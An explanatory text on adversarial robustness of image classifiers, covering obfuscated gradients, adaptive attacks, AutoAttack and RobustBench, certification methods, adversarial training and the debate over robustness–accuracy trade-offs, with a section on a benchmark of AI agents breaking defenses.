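Athalye and colleagues tested the nine defenses at ICLR 2018 that were presented as robust to white-box attacks without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets that the defenses' designers had chosen. The table shows four of the six.

| Defense | What it does to the image | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
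|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Turns each brightness value into a row of zeros and ones | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | Compresses it, or rebuilds it from patches of clean images | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Changes its size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Moves it towards images that a generative model considers likely | 46% | 9% |

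The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Some of the generator's own images are adversarial examples, so a perfect version of the defense would leave them unchanged and fail. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, which disrupts some of the adversarial examples, and the attack succeeded on 45% of images.

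Both defenses that did not obfuscate gradients were forms of adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its designers' claims.

Masking can also make adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% against its designers' own attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone, because the network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in training.

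### Warning signs

Some test results suggest that an attack is failing for the wrong reasons. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack finds more errors than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not succeed on every image.
- Random sampling inside the ball finds errors where gradient attacks find none.
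- A much larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

A search that always finds an error when one exists could not produce any of these results. The original evaluation of thermometer encoding showed one of these signs, since adversarial examples made on another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. But a defense can show none of the signs and still have masked gradients, so passing these checks does not establish robustness.

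### Attacks designed for one defense

In an adaptive attack, the attacker learns how a particular defense works and designs the attack for it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defense papers tested against such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They examined 13 recent defenses from leading conferences and, using only known techniques, reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the reported figure. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defense, without adapting it to the new one.

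One of the 13 was k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which is designed to make gradients useless. It replaces each layer's ReLU units with a rule that keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, so the loss consists of small plateaus separated by jumps. The gradient on one plateau gives no information about the next.

The k-WTA paper reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for an adversarially trained network. Its evaluation relied partly on transfer attacks, which usually succeed less than half the time and so can rarely refute a claim of 50% or less. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image before each step, which smooths out the jumps k-WTA creates. After 100 steps, accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training without k-WTA gives a far more robust network, so adding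 k-WTA had made the network worse.

Another defense tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and measuring how much the logits changed. PGD produces images with unusually high confidence, and the Carlini and Wagner attack produces images unusually close to the decision boundary, so the detector caught many of both. Its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4% at ε = 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that gave the image the same logits as an ordinary photograph from another class. The classifier mislabeled every resulting image, and the detector flagged only 17% of them. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector flagged none, although it flags some unmodified images.

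A third defense combined several generative networks with random sampling. It misclassified even unmodified images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly. No single attack would have defeated all 13 defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### AutoAttack

Much of a robustness test can still be automatic. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to run without any tuning by the user. It consists of four attacks:

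- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), a minimum-norm attack, also with nine target classes
- the gradient-free Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, the robust accuracy they measured was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the exception, the two figures differed by only 0.03 points, and its designers had used PGD with 180 restarts.

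The next table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each attack at a budget of about 8/255. The networks are one by Mądry and colleagues, 2020 defenses by Pang and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues, and a k-WTA network.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mådry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
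| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-WTA | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The second network would have seemed extremely robust if tested only with the cross-entropy attack. The DLR attack was the most dependable of the four across all the networks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best individual attack, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind.

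AutoAttack also needs a special version for randomized defenses that averages 20 gradients at each step. On all nine randomized networks tested, this version found a lower accuracy than the designers had reported, by more than 10 points in seven cases. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as a replacement for adaptive attacks.

The k-WTA result supports that advice. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ran Square Attack on the same network with 30 random starts instead of one, and the network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack's estimate of 18.50% had already shown that the original claim of 52.4% was far too high, but it was still more than twice the new figure.

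### What RobustBench can and cannot judge

RobustBench makes results comparable by fixing the images, the norm, the budget and the attack. Its ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Its maintainers run AutoAttack instead of relying on the designers' tests, and ask for a public paper and the network's weights. If any other attack gives a lower robust accuracy, the leaderboard lists that figure too.

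The k-WTA case led the maintainers to add an automatic warning that appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Square Attack is a black-box attack, so it should find few adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed. The warning suggests trying an adaptive attack.

RobustBench excludes three kinds of defense:

- networks whose input gradients are generally zero
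- networks that make random choices when classifying
- networks that run an optimization loop for each image

These groups of defenses correspond closely to the three forms of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues argue that, without a proof of robustness, such defenses often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test works reliably on them. They acknowledge that leaving them out could bias the leaderboard. A defense in one of these groups may be robust, but its designers have to show this with a certificate or with attacks designed for it.

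### Can AI agents break defenses?

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can automate the work that Tramèr and colleagues had said needs a person. An agent receives the code of a defense, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to produce altered images within the budget. The agent breaks the defense if robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy. A program can check this without human judgment by measuring the perturbations and counting the errors.

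The benchmark contains 51 defenses in their original research code and 24 that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises. Existing general-purpose coding agents broke none of them. The researchers therefore built an agent that runs the defense, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM and then extends the attack to PGD.

With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 research defenses to run and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13, and the full attack broke 11, or about 21%. Masked gradients caused several of the failures. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with a made-up step that summed the pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow.

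Success on exercises did not reliably predict success on research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research defenses. Claude Opus 4, a later model, broke 79% and 30%, according to a summary of *AutoAdvExBench* for the ICML conference. In the published version, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%.

These scores come from 2024 and 2025 models. Much stronger agents exist as of December 2026 and could probably do considerably better. But a perfect score may be impossible because the benchmark includes some adversarially trained networks. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack, so even that attack would not count as breaking it.

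*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando et al., 2025) argues that evaluation is even harder for language models. An image attack succeeds when the label is wrong and the perturbation is small enough. It is less clear how to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and there is no agreed limit on what an attacker may type.

### Exact verification

A certificate does not depend on how well an attacker searched. For a network of ReLU units, we can in principle check the whole ball exactly. Each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through. Once we fix which units are on, the network is linear, and linear programming finds the lowest score for that pattern.

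Suppose an attacker can change two pixels by up to 0.3 each, and the classifier is correct while the score

0.7 − max(0, δ₁ + δ₂) − max(0, δ₁ − δ₂)

is positive. Two units give four patterns:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Lowest score in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.7 − 2δ₁ | 0.1 |
| on | off | 0.7 − δ₁ − δ₂ | 0.1 |
| off | on | 0.7 − δ₁ + δ₂ | 0.1 |
| off | off | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The score is always at least 0.1, so the classifier is robust at this image. A quicker method bounds each unit separately. Either unit can reach 0.6, so this method gives a lower bound of 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.5, which is too low to prove robustness. The bound is loose because the units cannot both reach 0.6 at once. The quicker method can certify only budgets below 0.175, although the true robust radius is 0.35.

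With 100 undecided units, there can be about 10³⁰ patterns. Verification programs rule out many of them together, but *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete. A method that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c". In a simplified version of the proof, each variable becomes a pixel, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The original image is mid-gray and the attacker's budget is 0.5, so the attacker can set each pixel to any value from 0 to 1.

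For each pixel x, the network computes |2x − 1|, which equals 1 only when x is 0 or 1. For each clause, it adds the three terms, counting "not c" as 1 − c, and caps the total at 1. ReLU units can do both calculations in a single hidden layer. With n variables and m clauses, these values sum to n + m only if the pixel values form a solution.

If the classifier changes its answer when the sum exceeds n + m − ¼, the ball contains an error exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The margin of ¼ is small enough that rounding the pixels to 0 or 1 still gives a solution. An adversarial example is easy to check once found, but a method that always decides whether one exists would solve every such puzzle.

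### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyzes a method that works for large networks because it needs only their outputs. The method builds a new classifier g from an existing classifier f. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f on the noisy image, and repeats this many times. It then returns the label that f produced most often.

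If the most frequent label has probability at least p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B, then g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the function from the section on the definition, which converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. With p_B = 1 − p_A, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 when p_A = 0.9 and 1.16 when p_A = 0.99.

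The formula comes from considering the f that is worst for the defender. A perturbation δ moves the center of the noise. Among all regions that contain a share p_A of the original noise, the one that loses the most when the center moves is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. After the move, it contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). If ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), this share is above one half and the same label still wins the vote.

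The certificate is probabilistic because a program must estimate p_A from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, we can conclude that p_A is at least 0.9931, with a 0.1% chance of error. For σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous samples, the radius rises only to about 1.91. A larger σ increases the radius for a given p_A, but the extra noise makes it harder for f to recognize the image.

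The guarantee is also less useful under ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows perturbations with ℓ2 norms up to 1.74. Covering them all with σ = 0.5 requires p_A to be at least about 0.9998.

### Setting the two bounds side by side

Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues (2020) had trained to be easy to certify. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, proofs guarantee that the network classifies 93.32% of the 10,000 test images correctly under any allowed perturbation. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so only 64 images remain undecided. Zhang and colleagues had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, well above the upper bound from AutoAttack.

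Such close agreement is unusual. Croce and colleagues note that certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, especially when the network was not trained to be certified. RobustBench therefore reports only attack-based upper bounds, which are usually closer to the true value. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with large perturbations was not yet competitive with the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack. Certified accuracy can therefore be far below accuracy under attack because the proof method is weak or because the attack is.

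## What adversarial training achieves and what it costs

Adversarial training remained effective against adaptive attacks that broke most other early defenses, and it is still the usual way to make a network robust. It takes far more computation than ordinary training, and the resulting network usually classifies unmodified images less accurately.

### One pass of PGD training

For each batch of training images, PGD training takes a fixed number of PGD steps from random starting points, then updates the weights once on the perturbed images. Most of the computation goes into the attack. If a forward pass through the network, carrying gradients back to the pixels, and computing the weight gradients each count as one unit of computation, an ordinary update takes three units. An attack step takes two, because it needs no weight gradients. Seven attack steps and one update therefore take 17 units,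 nearly six times as much as ordinary training.

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255. With ordinary training, the network classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly. With PGD training, it classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images attacked with 20-step PGD. They thought larger networks would do better.

### Why size matters

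"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" bases its claim that robustness requires larger networks partly on MNIST experiments, which started with a tiny network and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest network had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a hidden layer of 64 units. Ordinary training made even small networks accurate, but PGD training at ε = 0.3 made them predict the same class for every image.

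The min-max objective can favor a network that gives the same output for every image. If the network assigns each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, its loss is ln 10, or about 2.30, on every image, and no perturbation can raise it. This is the best a network can do if it is too small to bring its average adversarial loss below 2.30. Larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss.

A robust boundary may also need a more complicated shape. Suppose the training set has two positive examples at (0.1, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.6) and a negative one at (0.5, 0.3). The best straight boundary is the horizontal line at 0.45, which gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15. At ε = 0.18 the squares around the three points still don't overlap, but no straight line separates the positive squares from the negative one, so the boundary has to bend around the negative example.

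Even with ordinary training, larger networks also resisted one-step attacks better, especially when the allowed perturbation was small. Adversarial examples transferred less well between larger networks.

### Robust overfitting

A large network can become robust on its training images without becoming robust on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this typically happens during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their network's robust accuracy on test images reached 56.8% soon after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. It fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on perturbed training images kept decreasing.

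This effect, called robust overfitting, is surprising because ordinary deep networks can often fit their training data completely with little harm to test accuracy. Unlike the sudden collapse of one-step training, robust overfitting develops over many epochs and affects networks trained with a strong attack.

An adversarially trained network can be much more accurate on its training images than on test images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD and measured a robust accuracy of about 93% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% and 83.5%, respectively. Yang and colleagues report that Rice, Wong and Kolter tried several standard remedies for overfitting, and that only early stopping helped to some extent.

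### More images

Another remedy is more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that learning to be robust takes more examples than learning to be accurate. According to Yang and colleagues, the paper's evidence is a linear classification problem in which ℓ∞ robustness needs more examples than plain accuracy.

For instance, suppose each example has 10,000 features. Each feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. A linear classifier reverses the signs of the training examples from the second class, then uses the average of all the training examples as its weights. The attacker can change every feature by 0.5.

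| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | about 57% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

With one training example, most of each weight is noise. The noise mostly cancels when the classifier scores a new example, so the classifier is accurate. But the attacker can lower the score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, and the noise does not cancel in that norm because it adds absolute values. Training on more examples averages out the noise in the weights.

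Labeled photographs are expensive, but an ordinary classifier can approximately label others. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues studied training with such data in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). RobustBench entries reproduced in *Initial Query*, a page on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, list their network at 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy is about 15 points higher than the 44.04% that the network of Mądry and colleagues scored under AutoAttack. The training recipes differed in other ways, so the extra data may not account for the whole gain.

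Training on computer-generated images also works. The same page lists an 18-layer network trained with 100 million such images. Its robust accuracy was 58.50%, close to that of the larger network by Carmon and colleagues.

### The TRADES objective

Zhang, Yu and colleagues changed the training objective in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They split the robust error into the share of images that the classifier already gets wrong and the share that it gets right until an attacker changes them. For the 2017 CIFAR-10 network, these shares are 12.7% and 41.5%, which add up to a robust error of 54.2%.

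Their objective, TRADES, has a term for each part:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x), p(x + δ)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. The second compares the network's class probabilities before and after the perturbation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p, q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ). The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The number β sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

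Two hypothetical networks sort images into two classes. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on an unmodified image and 0.6 on its worst perturbed version. Network B gives it 0.7 on both.

| Objective | Network A | Network B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 0.511 | 0.357 | B |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 0.332 | 0.357 | A |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 1.463 | 0.357 | B |

PGD training looks only at the perturbed image, so it always prefers B. With TRADES, the choice depends on β.

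Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD to measure robustness:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% |

TRADES did better than PGD training on both measures at every β. This advantage did not hold on a subset of ImageNet, where PGD training reached 90.33% clean and 82.25% robust accuracy. Raising β from 1 to 6 in TRADES on that subset lowered clean accuracy from 92.27% to 88.92% and raised robust accuracy only from 79.90% to 82.13%.

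TRADES also overfits. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 to 52.32% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, but it did not make the PGD-trained network more robust.

### Generated images and scaling laws

By 2023, the most robust CIFAR-10 networks combined TRADES with tens of millions of generated images. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), using images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step.

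Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied the limits of this approach in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million images, and usually showed each image only once. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones.

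They used ten PGD steps with TRADES, which they say requires nine times as much computation per training iteration as ordinary training. The rough count from the start of this section gives the same factor. The attack steps take 20 units, computing the outputs on the unmodified images takes 1, and the update takes 6 because it uses both versions of each image, for a total of 27 units compared with 3 for an ordinary iteration.

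In one of their scaling laws, the test loss of a network with N weights trained on D images is

A/N^a + B/D^b + E.

The researchers estimated the constants from their training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. E is the loss that would remain with a network of unlimited size and unlimited images. Both B and E are larger when the generated images are worse.

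The law also implies how to divide a computing budget between network size and number of images. With good images, the best network size grows as the 0.48 power of the computation, and the best number of images as the 0.52 power. With 100 times as much computation, the network should therefore be about 9 times as large and the number of images about 11 times as large. With very poor images, another version of the analysis implies that more of the budget should go to network size.

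By this standard, the network of Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million on more images, and it reached 71.59% robust accuracy. A larger run, with over 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million distinct generated images, reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy, above the previous record.

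Further scaling looks much less promising. The law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time 3,000 years. They attribute the limit to perturbed images that people also misclassify.

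The forecast extends a curve across roughly nine orders of magnitude of computation, so the exact ceiling is uncertain. Two formulas gave similar values for E, which is somewhat reassuring. But all the runs used one family of networks and nearly the same training recipe, and a better recipe could follow a different curve.

### The highest reported robustness

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record without further training. It adds a filter before each activation function, the nonlinear step in a layer. For each channel, the method computes the mean and standard deviation of the values over the training set. The filter then replaces values close to the mean with the mean and leaves the others unchanged. The rationale is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

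Adding the filter to the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues lowered its clean accuracy from 93.68% to 93.63% and raised its robust accuracy to 75.28%. These are some of the main results on CIFAR-10 since 2017, all measured with AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Network | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
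| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | Unlabeled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | Better generated images | 93.26% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | Scale and better use of computation | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | Filter added after training | 93.63% | 75.28% |

The last gain is less certain than the others. The filter's output does not change when its input moves within the blocked range, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients, but they point out that adding the filter to an 18-layer network also raised accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack, from 57.37% to 60.30%.

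They also tested the small network with an adaptive attack that discourages perturbations the filter would block. Accuracy was 53.56% under this attack, compared with 53.89% under ordinary PGD and 51.56% without the filter. But the attack as they describe it does not use BPDA, the standard method for attacking a model that contains a step with no useful gradient, and they did not run it on the record network. Stronger attacks could erase part of the 1.57-point gain.

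The method also set records of 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and 62.12% on ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists these networks as the most robust on RobustBench. The newest network in that comparison is from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind current research.

### Comparing robust networks with ordinary ones

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but seldom the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of the same design. Bunzel collected this figure for the 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. The table gives their average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, from three kinds of baseline. The last column excludes networks for which Bunzel had to substitute a baseline of a related design.

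| Images and budget | Robust networks | Best ordinary network | Same or similar design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary network mixes the effect of robust training with the effects of different designs and training data. The design-matched figures are more useful, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. All the ImageNet matches are exact, but only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 matches are.

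At least one of the CIFAR-100 matches appears to be wrong. Bunzel reports that the most robust network has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which is 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the stand-in network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. A well-known similar network scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too large. The 14.0-point gap from exact matches is more trustworthy, though it comes from only ten networks.

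Newer robust networks lose less clean accuracy. On ImageNet, their average clean accuracy rose from 62.56% for networks published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% clean accuracy, about 6 points below the best ordinary network.

### The case for an unavoidable cost

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that some of this loss may be unavoidable, however good the training. They construct a two-class problem in which they can prove it. Here is a version with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones:

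1. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time.
2. Each weak feature averages +0.03 in the positive class and −0.03 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is almost useless. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time.
3. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can lower every weak feature of a positive example by 0.06, which moves the average from +0.03 to −0.03. The same budget barely changes the strong feature.
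4. After this attack, a positive example whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like an unmodified negative example whose strong feature is wrong.

No classifier can distinguish these two groups. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of the unmodified examples in each class. Negative examples with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of their class, so it can classify at most a fifth of them as positive. It therefore classifies at most a fifth of the attacked positive examples in the matching group correctly, and its robust accuracy can't exceed 19%.

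If the strong feature is right with probability p and the clean error is e, robust accuracy is at most e · p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. More data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the distribution itself.

Their experiments showed a similar pattern. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they trained on only a few MNIST images, but as the training set grew, the clean accuracy of the robust networks fell below that of the ordinary ones. In linear classifiers for MNIST, ordinary training gave weight to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave them none.

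### Learning from wrong labels

The argument applies to photographs only if they contain patterns like the weak features, which predict the class but are easy for an attacker to reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such patterns.

They define a feature as any number computed from an image, such as a measure of how furry the object looks. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the most harmful perturbation of each image. In the example above, the attack lowers the average for a weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 and for the strong feature from 0.90 to 0.84.

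To test whether real images contain useful features that are not robust, they built a training set with labels that look wrong to people:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the perturbed image "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels.

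In one version, they chose the new class at random for each image. In the other, they gave all images from the same original class the same new label, so all dog images might be labeled as cats. The table gives accuracy on the unmodified test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
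| Perturbed images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with fixed labels is the harder test. A network that learned from what people can see would learn to label dogs as cats, and would then misclassify ordinary photographs of dogs. Yet the new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also hold for real photographs.

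In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. For each image, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until that network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original image. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was considerably robust on the original test set. Both experiments suggest that fragile but informative patterns in the data are an important cause of adversarial examples.

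Non-robust features are not the only possible cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not use these features and cannot teach a new network to classify real images. When the labels are random, the perturbations can also leave a slight trace of robust features, but Gabriel Goh found that this accounts for only a small amount of accuracy.

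A network that ignores fragile features loses information about the class, which would explain a drop in clean accuracy. But the drop is unavoidable only if the robust features alone can't give the same accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training still produces a fragile one.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

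Yang and colleagues replied that the classes in standard image collections are too far apart for accuracy and robustness to conflict inherently. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two training images with different labels in collections including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

| Images | Usual ε in their tests | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
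| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Subset of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

All these distances are more than twice ε, so the ε-balls around images of different classes don't overlap. For SVHN and ImageNet, this holds after removing a few duplicates and very noisy images. Distances from test images to training images of other classes are also large enough to prevent overlap.

If every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of another, a classifier that chooses the class containing the nearest possible image is perfect for any budget below r. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from all the others. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent and attribute it to current training methods. The large gaps between training and test accuracy, and the improvement from dropout,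 support this conclusion.

The distances are weaker evidence than they seem. They cover only the collected images, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and not every image the classes could contain. Large distances between samples also can't rule out an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness, because in thousands of dimensions noise alone puts any two examples far apart. Yang and colleagues object that the problem of Tsipras and colleagues lacks separation because its bell curves overlap, but a sample from that problem would pass the same test. Among 50,000 examples drawn from the version above, the closest pair with different labels would be roughly 4 apart, about 70 times the attacker's budget of 0.06, even though the trade-off exists.

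### Does the definition create the conflict?

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) attributes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to the way robustness is defined. The standard definition requires a classifier to keep the original label throughout the norm ball, even where another label would be more accurate. In the earlier example with a threshold at 0.5, the perfect classifier lost 20 points for this reason.

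The problem of Tsipras and colleagues has the same property. If a positive example has a correct strong feature and its weak features are shifted by 0.06, an example with the resulting values is typically negative in the unmodified data, with odds of about three million to one. A classifier that answers "negative" gives the best available answer for its input, but the standard definition counts this as an error. Defining the correct answer as the most likely label at the perturbed point would remove the conflict.

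This reply works less well for photographs. A picture of a dog usually still shows a dog after a change of 8/255, so the label "cat" is wrong under either definition. With a different definition, mistakes on images whose content has changed may no longer count as errors, but the many mistakes on images that people still recognize would.

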